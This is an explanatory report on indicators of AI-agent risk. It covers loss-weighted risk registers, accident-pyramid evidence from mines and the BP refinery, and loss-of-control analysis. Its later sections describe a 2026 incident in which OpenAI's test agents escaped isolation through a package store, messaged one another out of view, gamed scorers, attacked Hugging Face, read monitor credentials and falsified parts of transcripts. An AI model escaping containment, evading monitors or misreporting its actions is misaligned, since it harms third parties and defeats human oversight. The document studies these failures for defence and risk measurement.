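Suppose the controls remove 80% of the expected loss from each of nine $10,000 risks and 30% from one $910,000 risk. The residual loss is 9 × $10,000 × 0.2 + $910,000 × 0.7, or $655,000. The controls therefore remove 34.5% of the original $1,000,000 expected loss, even though every risk in the register has a working control.

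Dixon proposes a similar sum for whole categories of risk, such as privacy and cybersecurity, but also multiplies each category by its share of the company's past losses. A category that has never caused a loss therefore gets a weight of zero, however dangerous it is, which is a problem for new technology. If the risk estimates are already in dollars, the weights also count the size of losses twice. A category with 90% of the expected loss and 90% of past losses would make up almost 99% of the weighted total.

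### What the loss-weighted figure assumes

The formula needs a probability for each risk, and the largest risks are often the hardest to estimate. The $910,000 expected loss from the double payout could come from a 9.1% chance each year of losing $10 million. If the true chance is 2%, the expected loss is $200,000, and eliminating the nine small risks removes 31% of the total instead of 9%. If the true chance is 20%, eliminating them removes only 4%. Three years without a double payout would not show which is right, because the probability of that is 94% if the annual chance is 2% and 51% if it is 20%.

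The company should therefore report a range. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way to do this when several teams have estimated the same risk. The lowest estimate is the best case, the highest is the worst case, and the mean of the others is the most likely value. The range shows how much the teams disagree, but it doesn't help if they are all too optimistic.

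Severity causes a different problem if the company enters the share of errors that a control stops instead of the share of loss that it prevents. If a monitor stops 90 errors of $1,000 each but misses ten of $20,000 each, it stops 90% of the errors but prevents only 31% of the loss. Some harms have no obvious price, such as the disclosure of a customer's address to a violent former partner. If the company enters only its likely legal costs, it will understate the harm.

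Adding up the rows also assumes that they don't overlap. If a register listed both "agent writes wrong bank details" and "company pays the wrong person", the sum would include the same loss twice, because the first leads to the second. Quinn and colleagues advise managers to remove rows that are really threats, vulnerabilities or audit findings, after discussing them with the register's owner.

Two risks can also do more damage together than separately. NIST gives the example of a website outage and a help-desk outage, which may need a third row for both happening at once. At the payments company, agents might corrupt bank details on a day when automatic messages to customers have also failed. Customers would then have no warning before the next payment.

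A shared cause may not affect the expected loss. Suppose ten risks each have a 1% chance per year of costing $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year whether they occur separately or together. If they are independent, the chance that five or more occur in the same year is about one in 40 million. If they occur together because all ten controls fail when a shared log stops, the company has a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million.

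### Rare catastrophes

Two very different risks can have the same expected loss. Suppose a company's agents make about 100 small refund errors a year at $100 each, for an expected annual loss of $10,000. They also have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, which adds another $10,000 in expected loss. Eliminating either risk would improve the share of risks mitigated, weighted by expected loss, by the same amount, even though the company could easily absorb the refund errors and the $10 million loss would close it.

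Dixon calls expected loss "useful but incomplete" and adds two measures from finance. Value at risk, at the 95% level, is the loss that the company will stay within in 95% of years. For the small errors it is about $12,000. For the catastrophe it is zero, because 999 years out of 1,000 pass without a loss, so this measure makes the catastrophe look like the safer of the two. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the years that exceed the value at risk, and for the catastrophe this is the full $10 million. (Another common version averages the worst 5% of years, most of which have no loss here, and gives $200,000.)

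These measures still depend on someone's estimate that the chance is one in 1,000, which the company can't check against its own history. Catastrophic risks therefore need separate limits. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. They quote NIST's AI risk framework, which recommends that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the developer can manage them. A payments company might cap the combined amount its agents can pay out in a day. The cap limits the loss even if the probability estimate is badly wrong, and a good score on the other risks should not excuse a breach of it.

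The board may never see a rare but catastrophic risk if the register passes through several levels of management. Quinn and colleagues expect managers to leave some risks out of the next level's register because they are so infrequent or have such minor consequences. A manager who considered only frequency would drop the one-in-1,000 catastrophe and keep the refund errors. Under the same guidance, senior risk managers review key risks for the top-level register, but they can review only those that reach them.

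### Risks missing from the register

The number of rows also depends on how finely the company divides its risks. Quinn and colleagues describe three departments that each list the theft of different confidential documents, and a manager who combines them into one risk. Combining risks makes the register easier to read, but it can change the score. If the payments company merges its two unmitigated risks with a similar mitigated one and counts the result as unmitigated, its score rises from 18 out of 20 (90%) to 17 out of 18 (94%), although the company is no safer.

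Teams may also respond differently to the same risk. If two teams have mitigated a risk and a third has accepted it, Quinn and colleagues allow the combined register to list the risk as two entries, one for each response, or as one entry with both responses. The company could count two entries as one mitigated risk out of two, and a single entry as either one out of one or none out of one.

A bigger problem is that the register contains only the risks somebody has thought of. Suppose the company spends a month looking for new ways its agents could cause harm and finds five. Its score falls from 90% (18 out of 20) to 72% (18 out of 25). The agents are no more dangerous than before, because the five risks already existed, and the company can now do something about those risks. A manager who wants to keep the score high therefore has a reason not to look for new risks.

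To keep newly found risks from lowering the share mitigated, the company can fix the list at the start of the year and report later additions separately. For example, it could report that it has mitigated 18 of the 20 risks known in January and none of the five found since. It can also check how many real events match a risk in the register. If four of the 24 near misses in the invented month match none, the register has gaps. If all 24 match, that is weaker evidence that the register is complete, because the check can't reveal a missing risk that has never caused a near miss. NIST warns that large, interconnected systems can produce "unknowable, emergent risks", which a company may miss if it studies each part separately.

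### Looking for risks between the controls

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tested whether three methods from older safety-critical industries could find loss of control risks. They studied a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent that can change the company's own software. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed the developer's safeguards from public documents and assumed that it already had monitoring, human code review and restricted environments for at least some agents.

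Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) starts from a description of how an organisation is meant to work. For each control, it asks who is responsible, what they can do and how they learn whether it worked. The analysis found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Four important tasks had no named person or team:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the summaries that California requires;
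- pausing or restricting the agent if confidence in it falls;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

The documents also named someone who could allow an AI model to be used inside the company before a full audit, but according to Carlucci and colleagues, they named no one who could scale that use back. This finding is less clear than the finding of four missing owners, because in their own governance model the same executive can restrict deployment as part of broader decisions. They also caution that companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly.

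System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an organisation as layers of controllers, each giving instructions to the level below and receiving information back. Analysts then identify when each instruction could be dangerous, such as when nobody gives it, someone gives it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it ends too soon or continues too long. In one resulting scenario, a stop command works correctly but arrives after the agent has done the damage, possibly because of a slow approval procedure or a late alert. Stopping the agent may also fail to stop programs it has already started. A language model generated about 250 such scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another instance of the model grouped them into 35 types.

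The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for harm that can develop even when every control works as designed. It maps the tasks that people and machines carry out, then asks what happens when ordinary variation in several tasks combines. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

- Staff grant more exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never found a real problem, and review more changes with the same number of people. All the controls weaken together.
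- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitor is still set up for the old model.
- The agent writes more and more of the code and tests, so its mistakes become part of the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

A percentage based on installed controls would miss all of these problems, and most could also get past a one-off test.

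| Finding | What the register would still show |
|---|---|
| Nobody maintains the access policy | Access control installed |
| The stop command arrives too late | Stop command installed, and tested on an idle agent |
| Exceptions build up and staff remove alerts | The same controls as last year |
| The monitor is set up for an older model | A passed test, from before the change of model |
| The agent's own tests set the standard | All tests passed |
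| Reviewers rely on the agent's explanation | A human reviewer for every change |

The payments company should add a row for each finding, but gradual weakening doesn't fit well into its own row because it affects many others. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of wrong account numbers, independently of one another. Together they miss one in 1,000. If a busy year raises each miss rate to 30%, they miss 27 in 1,000, so the loss from this risk rises 27-fold while every entry in the register stays the same.

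The study shows only that the methods can suggest plausible problems, without establishing that they occur. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it is a poor guide to an agent that deliberately evades them. Other analysts could draw the system differently and find different hazards. The researchers declined to estimate likelihood or severity, because without operating data the numbers would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding", so their findings can't be used directly in the loss-weighted formula. The researchers recommend tracking whether controls stay effective, for example through the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the volume of agents' changes compared with reviewers' capacity.

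### When the simple percentage is useful

The simple percentage is useful as a measure of work completed. It needs no estimates of probability or cost, and an auditor can verify it by checking whether each control is running. If the company planned eighteen controls and has installed only five, the board knows that thirteen risks, whatever their size, lack the protection it approved. If the figure is high, the board knows that staff did what they had agreed to do.

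Some classifications separate mitigation work from its results. Pearson IT Certification's *Security Metrics Development and Implementation Based on NIST Directives* distinguishes between measures of whether controls are in place, of what results they produce and of how security events affect the organisation. Vanta, a compliance-software company, lists completion of treatment plans separately from control effectiveness and residual risk. The payments company's figure falls under completion of treatment plans.

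A company that reports this share should avoid the word "mitigated" in the label and state what it counted, which list it used and what it left out. The label could read, "Controls are installed for 15 of the 20 agent risks listed on 1 January. Three more have controls that are not yet installed, and two were accepted without a control. Another five risks have been found since January, and none has a control." The company should report the estimated residual loss on a separate line with its range, and each catastrophic risk on its own line with its own limit.

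## Whether the indicators predict serious harm

The payments company records small mistakes every month, but its agents have never sent a whole day's payouts twice. It has no past cases from which to estimate the risk of that failure, so it would like to use the small mistakes as a warning. Safety researchers have argued since the 1930s about whether small mistakes predict serious harm.

### Heinrich's accident pyramid

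In 1931 the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he wrote that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. These numbers form a pyramid or triangle, with the major injury at the top.

Halving a factory's minor accidents will also halve its major ones only if both have the same causes. Many safety managers left out this condition when they drew that conclusion from the 300:29:1 ratio. Suppose the payments company has 300 misspelled names and 29 duplicate reminders for every double payout. A spelling check would remove the misspelled names but leave a double payout just as likely.

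The ratio is also doubtful. Fred Manuele, a safety writer, pointed out in 2002 that Heinrich had changed it in later editions without explanation, and that Heinrich's original files no longer exist. Later studies disagree about the ratio. Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* cites one study that found no fixed ratio in healthcare and several that found proportional ratios elsewhere. Studies also disagree on whether minor and severe accidents share causes.

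Most of the earlier ratios came from data that combined many workplaces, so they could not show whether a workplace with more minor accidents is more likely to have a fatal one later, which is what a manager needs to know.

### A test on 27,446 mines

Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from the US mine safety regulator for 2000 to 2012. For each of 27,446 mines, they counted the near misses and injuries in one year and estimated how each additional event changed the odds of at least one death there in the next year. The near misses were events that mines had to report even when nobody was hurt, such as roof falls, fires and hoist failures. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

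Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, presented the results for the mining industry:

| Each additional event in the previous year | Odds of a fatal year multiplied by | After adjusting for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury with medical treatment only | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
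| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Once the researchers adjusted for hours worked and for the other kinds of event, neither kind of ordinary injury was a statistically significant predictor of deaths. Before that adjustment, every kind of lesser event predicted deaths, as the middle column shows, which seems to support Heinrich. But a mine with 1,000 workers will have more cut hands and more chances of a death than a mine with ten, even if the two are equally safe per hour.

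The effect of mine size is clearest in a second analysis, which counted the working days each mine lost or restricted because of injuries. Mines with more than 100 such days in a year were 17 times as likely to have a death in the next year as mines with none. Adjusting for hours alone reduced this to 2.7 times. For mines with 1 to 16 such days, the adjustment removed the difference. Moore and colleagues warn that adjusting for hours may also hide part of a real effect, so they treat the two sets of results as upper and lower limits.

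Even the remaining effects are too small to forecast a death at a particular mine. The average mine was active for about eight of the 13 years, so a death occurred in roughly one mine-year in 300. A 37% increase would raise that to about one in 220, which could still help a regulator decide which mines to inspect first. Yearly counts were also slow to give warning, but when Yorio and Moore counted events by month instead, none of the four kinds predicted deaths, because most months had no events.

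### Small and large failures with different causes

The same records show how much the causes differ between minor and fatal events.

| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with medical treatment only | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 28.9% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 15.5% | Not in the top ten |
| Roof falls | 8.8% | 3.5% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | Not in the top ten | 34.6% | Not in the top ten |

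A mine that prevented every injury from handling materials would cut its medical-treatment injuries by about a third but barely change its risk of a death. It could learn a lot about roof hazards from its near-miss count but almost nothing about trucks and conveyors, the leading cause of death, probably because the reporting rules list roof falls and fires but not a truck that narrowly misses a worker.

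Yet events can predict deaths without having the same immediate causes. Of the four kinds of event, a permanently disabling injury raised the odds of a death the most, although 46% of such injuries came from handling material. Perhaps badly run mines have more disabling injuries and more deaths. If so, the injury count is a useful warning about the mine, but reducing the count by giving everyone better gloves would not prevent many deaths.

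Near misses are informative about serious events of the same causal type, which is a narrower claim than Heinrich's and easier to defend. Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality* summarises a Campbell Institute white paper's argument that only some near misses contain the precursors of a serious injury. At the payments company, money can go to a wrong account only if an agent first writes the wrong account number. The monitor and the staff who respond to it stop about 53% of those errors. If the agents write twice as many wrong numbers and the controls stop the same share, about twice as many wrong payments will go out. The company can work this out without a universal ratio because it knows how one event leads to the other.

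To assess the risk of a double payout, a company should count payout files that an agent submitted twice and the bank rejected. Misspelled names and wrong account numbers are not part of the sequence that leads to a double payout.

The mining results fit the narrower claim only loosely. Near misses, most of which were roof falls, still predicted deaths after the adjustments, while minor injuries did not. Moore and colleagues suggest one explanation is that minor injuries and deaths may have different causes. They could not test each cause separately because there were too few deaths.

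### Low injury rates before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with flammable liquid while a unit was being restarted. Emergency valves opened, and the liquid poured into a drum with a chimney open to the air. It shot out of the chimney and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a digest by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

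As described earlier, the refinery's injury rate was about a third of the industry average. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, found that BP had considerably improved its personal safety (accidents such as slips and falls) and took this as a sign that its process safety (releases of dangerous substances, fires and explosions) was acceptable too. But explosions are so rare that they hardly affect an injury rate in a normal year, so a refinery can have a low rate for years while its valves and alarms deteriorate.

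BP's reporting made the problem harder to see. Its 2005 annual safety report to a committee of the board tracked six main measures: deaths, two injury rates, uncontrolled releases, greenhouse gas emissions, and fines. Managers also combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up the company, so the total could hide a bad result at one site.

Choosing a better indicator than injury rates would not have been enough unless BP acted on it. The company did have more relevant data. In 2003 it had decided to monitor leaks and overdue equipment inspections. Leaks at Texas City rose by half between 2002 and 2004, and the refinery had 1,788 overdue inspections in 2004. Three incidents at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000 had also shown that injury rates were a poor measure of major accident risk. The panel concluded that BP apparently did not understand or accept what its process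 safety data indicated.

The inspection figures also had faults. Toledo counted every point at which inspectors measure the thickness of a pipe, while Carson counted whole piping systems, so Toledo's 1,803 overdue piping inspections in 2005 were not comparable with Carson's total of about 360. Cherry Point reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes there that were overdue for inspection. If a board had ranked the refineries by this indicator, the ranking would have reflected differences in counting methods as well as in maintenance.

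### Indicators for process safety

After the explosion, CSB recommended that companies and unions agree on indicators for process safety. An industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, published guidance in December 2007, and a formal standard, ANSI/API RP 754, followed in April 2010. The standard has four tiers:

- Tier 1 covers the most serious releases of dangerous material.
- Tier 2 covers less serious releases.
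- Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure that forces a relief valve to open.
- Tier 4 covers the routine work that keeps the plant safe, such as inspections and training.

CSB describes the first two tiers as suitable for nationwide public reporting and the other two as meant for use within a plant. Under the 2021 edition, companies must weight releases by severity and can no longer count large and small ones equally.

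The tiers still form a pyramid, with rare disasters at the top and common weaknesses at the bottom. Unlike in Heinrich's pyramid, every level concerns dangerous material escaping from the plant, so a fall in cut hands can't improve the result. The payments company could build similar tiers for bank details, with large payments to wrong accounts at the top, then small ones, then wrong account numbers caught in time, and overdue tests of the monitor at the bottom.

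The CSB counts the standard among the improvements since 2005. Its adoption shows that companies now track more relevant events, but showing how well the lower tiers predict explosions would require a comparison like the one for mines.

### A simulation of AI agents in hospitals

For AI agents, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, tried to examine prediction without real data. They proposed a way of governing hospital agents and, because no hospital had yet used it, tested it in a computer simulation. It tracked seven KPIs:

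- the share of agents with a named owner;
- the median time to revoke an agent's credentials after its retirement or a change in its role;
- the share of tool calls with a recorded decision to allow or deny them;
- the share of orphan agents, which run without an active owner or approval;
- the share of workflows that use only the minimum necessary patient data;
- the control drift rate, which is the share of agents operating outside their approved settings;
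- the number of agent-related incidents per agent per month.

The last of these is the harm that the others might predict. Most of the rest are really control indicators.

The simulation covered six months at three invented organisations, which started with 4, 10 and 22 agents. Prakash and colleagues assumed how often things would go wrong and did not calibrate any of these rates against real hospitals. For example, each month an agent had a base chance of 8% of drifting from its approved role and 5% of losing its owner. The researchers adjusted some of the rates for agents with more access to patient data or more critical tasks.

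They then checked whether two of the indicators, the orphan share and the drift rate, correlated with the incident rate one month later, but only for organisations with no governance of their agents. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, −1 means that one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

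| Simulated organisation | Agents at the start | Correlation with incidents one month later |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 0.42 to 0.43 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| Large | 22 | −0.48 to −0.47 |

A correlation of 0.6 means that a straight-line forecast from the indicator would account for 36% of the variation in incidents. Some of that correlation may arise only because both measures change over time. In a simulated organisation with no governance, ownership gets worse each month, and if incidents also become more common, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. A forecast based only on the number of months since the start might have done equally well, but Prakash and colleagues did not report that comparison.

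In the large organisation, more orphan agents preceded fewer incidents. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the incident rate had levelled off while the orphan share kept rising. If real organisations behaved this way, an indicator that worked with ten agents could mislead as an organisation added more. A threshold from a small pilot might therefore not suit the full system.

However, these data are simulated, and the simulation's rules generate both the indicators and the incidents. The correlations therefore follow from the assumptions, and even a correlation of 0.9 would not have been evidence about a real hospital. Prakash and colleagues describe their results as projections and conclude that at large organisations the KPIs are better for managing agents than for predicting incidents.

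### No serious incidents in 90,000 runs

Some managers will prefer the simpler argument that the agents have worked for months without a serious incident. Suppose none of the payments company's 90,000 runs that edited customer records from April to June caused a loss above $10,000. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such losses is about 3 ÷ 90,000, or 1 in 30,000 runs.

The company makes about 30,000 of these runs a month, so a quarter without a serious loss is compatible with an average of one a month. The true rate may be far lower, but the absence of losses doesn't establish that. To bring the upper bound down to one serious loss per million runs, the company would need three million runs without a serious loss, which would take more than eight years at the current volume.

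Even the bound of 1 in 30,000 requires the company to have detected every serious loss and the risk per run to have stayed the same. If either condition fails, fewer of the runs count as evidence:

| What the company finds out | Runs that count as evidence | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| It would have noticed only half of all serious losses | Equivalent to 45,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
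| A new AI model replaced the old one after 60,000 runs | 30,000 for the new model | 1 in 10,000 |
| The agents gained permission to make instant payouts 500 runs ago | 500 with that permission | 1 in 167 |

A wrong account number from late June may not cause a wrong payment until August, so the company should wait before it reports zero. A new permission is a greater problem because an agent could not have made an instant payout before the change, so the other 89,500 runs provide no evidence about that risk. A new model might be safer, but the company would have to show this with tests or new runs.

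The runs also have to be independent. If the main danger is a faulty instruction that affects every agent on the day someone introduces it, the company has 91 days of evidence, not 90,000 separate trials. With no bad days in 91, the upper bound on the rate of bad days is about 3%, or 12 a year. The Baker panel warned refineries about drawing comfort from time without an accident, because people can become complacent while the safeguards deteriorate.

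### How an organisation could test an indicator

The payments company can check whether near misses predict losses by comparing forecasts with what happens. It should first write down exactly what it will count. The indicator could be the number of distinct near misses with wrong bank details per 10,000 runs from January to June. The outcome could be the number of payments above $1,000 that go to wrong accounts from July to December and that staff find within 90 days.

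Fixing these in advance stops the company from searching for whichever measure happens to fit. If it tested seven useless, unrelated indicators, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.95^7). Trying several cut-offs creates the same problem. Yorio and Moore chose their groups (1 to 16, 17 to 100 and more than 100 lost days) after trying various groupings on the same data they used to report the effects, so their results may look stronger than they would on new data.

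A test of whether the indicators predict serious harm has to use data from a later period, not a random sample of the same months. If a faulty instruction causes both near misses and losses in March, a random split would put some of its effects in each half, and the indicator would seem to predict a fault that had already occurred.

Finally, the company needs a comparison forecast based only on the number of runs, because the mining study showed how much of an indicator's apparent predictive power can come from size. Suppose that in the previous year the company had one wrong payment above $1,000 for every 10,000 runs, and three near misses for every such payment. It has four groups of agents and knows how many runs each will make from July to December. The comparison forecast divides each group's runs by 10,000. The near-miss forecast multiplies those runs by the group's near-miss rate per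 run from January to June, then divides by three.

| Group | Runs, July to December | Near misses per 10,000 runs, January to June | Forecast from runs alone | Forecast using near misses | Actual wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 30,000 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 20,000 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 10,000 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The forecast based on runs alone is off by a total of four payments across the groups, and the forecast using near misses is off by two. With only 12 wrong payments, this difference is weak evidence that near misses improve the forecast. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the results are only about 1.9 times as likely under the forecast using near misses as under the one based on runs alone. With ten times as many payments in the same proportions, they would be about 530 times as likely, and the company would have good reason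 to rely on the indicator.

Managers will also react to the indicator during the test. If the manager of group C sees the group's high near-miss rate and adds a second check, that check may prevent the predicted losses and make a useful forecast look wrong. The company shouldn't hold back a sensible response to protect the test. It should record when each group added or changed a control and analyse those groups separately. It should also test the indicator again after a change of model or permissions.

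A test like this can show whether near misses predict losses of a few thousand dollars, but not whether they predict a double payout that happens once a decade or less often, because one company would wait decades for enough cases. An average mine would have had a year with a death only about once in 300 years, and Yorio and Moore could study deaths only because thousands of mines had to report the same events to one regulator. Companies that use AI agents would similarly have to pool their records, but the survey by Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

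## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about the indicators

Without a shared record of near misses, outsiders can test the three indicators only against incidents that have become public. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented, because the victim, the company whose agents carried it out and an outside evaluator have all published accounts. Those accounts include enough times to calculate how long detection took, but the result ranges from almost zero to more than eleven days, depending on which event is counted as the start.

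### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it tried to keep the agents off the internet. They could still install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its own network. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents reached the internet through Artifactory at 00:06 on 8 July. (All times are UTC.)

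METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages by creating folders in Artifactory. Many of them had an impossible task, because nobody could exploit the weakness in their software. They looked for ways to fool the scoring program instead, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face in search of clues.

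At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, an agent obtained a Hugging Face server's credentials from the server itself. By 16:07 agents were running commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face's security team cut off their access on Monday. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports that the last action in the company's reconstruction came at 14:14 that day. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

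OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, after its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

### How long detection took

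| Start of the clock | Who noticed | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face, 11 July 04:38 | Hugging Face, by 13 July 14:14 | At most 58 hours |
| The same | OpenAI, on 20 July | About 9 days |
| Agents reached the internet, 8 July 00:06 | An OpenAI monitoring tool, 19 July 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, 26 May | An OpenAI team, around the same time | Close to zero |

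Hugging Face has not published the exact time it detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says only that it was "earlier this week". If that week began on Monday, detection took between 43 and 58 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests the weekend caused part of the delay, though the company doesn't say so.

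OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only because its agents had kept going and triggered an alert elsewhere. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might soon have raised the alarm. Either way, a company that wants to know how good its monitors are should separately record the incidents it discovered by accident or through an outsider.

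OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI has not said when a person first read the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was in detection and how much was in containment.

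The dates took weeks to emerge. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) noted on 29 July that it was still unclear when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) filled in many of the dates from a conference talk by OpenAI, and put OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July. The technical report later put it on 17 July. A one-day discrepancy hardly matters here, but it would matter a great deal for an incident that lasted two hours.

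### Warnings before July

OpenAI had seen several earlier signs that its agents were using Artifactory to get around their limits.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to break into Artifactory to reach files online, and failed | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through Artifactory | A team noticed disallowed internet access and some of the messages between agents |
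| 26–27 June | They took administrator control of Artifactory and scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their activity crashed Artifactory | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found |
| 7–8 July | They reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory | OpenAI had just resumed its hacking tests |

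The failed attempt on 8 May was a near miss. On 26 May, agents with internet access in an unrelated training run went further. They found Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository. A company that counts unauthorised access as harm would have recorded this as an incident, more than six weeks before the attack in July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Mostly, OpenAI noticed the warnings but failed to act on them. Detection was quick in May and June, so a dashboard that showed only time to detection would have looked reassuring. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or understand its significance, when they dealt with the crash in July.

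The number of near misses would not have helped much either. A handful of events in two months is too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI was running a huge number of agents. But Artifactory was involved every time. If each record had named the component that failed, anyone reading the records together could have asked why agents kept returning to Artifactory.

That is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many other alerts its staff investigated that summer and rightly closed. If hundreds of them resembled the 27 June alert, the decision to let the test continue would be easier to understand, and a rule to stop testing after every such alert would have had low precision.

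OpenAI has since reviewed the training of the research model responsible for most of the attack. It used AI to search the model's written reasoning for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate, which did not account for severity, stayed roughly constant during one training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data that the agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common.

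This is the best public evidence that a near-miss indicator could have given warning of an agent incident, but OpenAI calculated the indicator after the attack, when the company knew what to look for. To test whether the indicator predicts incidents, OpenAI would have to apply the same search to training runs that led to none. If serious cases rose just as sharply in those runs, the rise would not be a useful warning.

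### What the controls did

The monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the tests where the attack began, so their catch rate made no difference. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, some of the safeguards it uses in its products (standard instructions and surrounding software) cut the models' tendency to compromise other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. They would therefore be over 99% effective where they apply. None of these runs in July had those safeguards, so the safeguards prevented no harm.

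Repairing Artifactory had a different weakness. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online at 01:16 on 6 July, without the shared credentials agents had used and with the vulnerable routes blocked. Less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet through it by another method. An indicator for "known flaws repaired" could have stood at 100% throughout. At 12:56 on 6 July, the rebuilt version had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. The controls worked that time, but the attempts were a sign that agents were still looking for a way out. A count of such attempts might have been more useful than the list of repairs.

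Several security tools at Hugging Face produced signals during the attack. According to noze, nobody had set the alerts to a high enough priority, and the company did not connect them while the attack was under way. The failure therefore came late in the chain from coverage to response. Hugging Face could have scored perfectly on a seeded test that checked only whether each tool raised an alert.

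Hugging Face also had to decode much of the agents' traffic before it could measure the damage, because the agents had scrambled the data they sent. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the scrambling key. A company that relied on the first search would have reported a much smaller theft.

The agents' own records may also be unreliable. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained places where an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors and scoring programs read. Both statements may be true if the agents altered one record and the monitors read another, but the published accounts don't show whether this happened. An organisation that uses transcripts to count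 near misses should compare a sample of them with logs that the agent can't alter.

METR's investigation doesn't provide an independent check of OpenAI's detection times. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside the agreed scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

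### Runs, actions and harms

An incident rate depends on what is counted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found 19 unauthorised internet actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

- Counted by run, the rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%.
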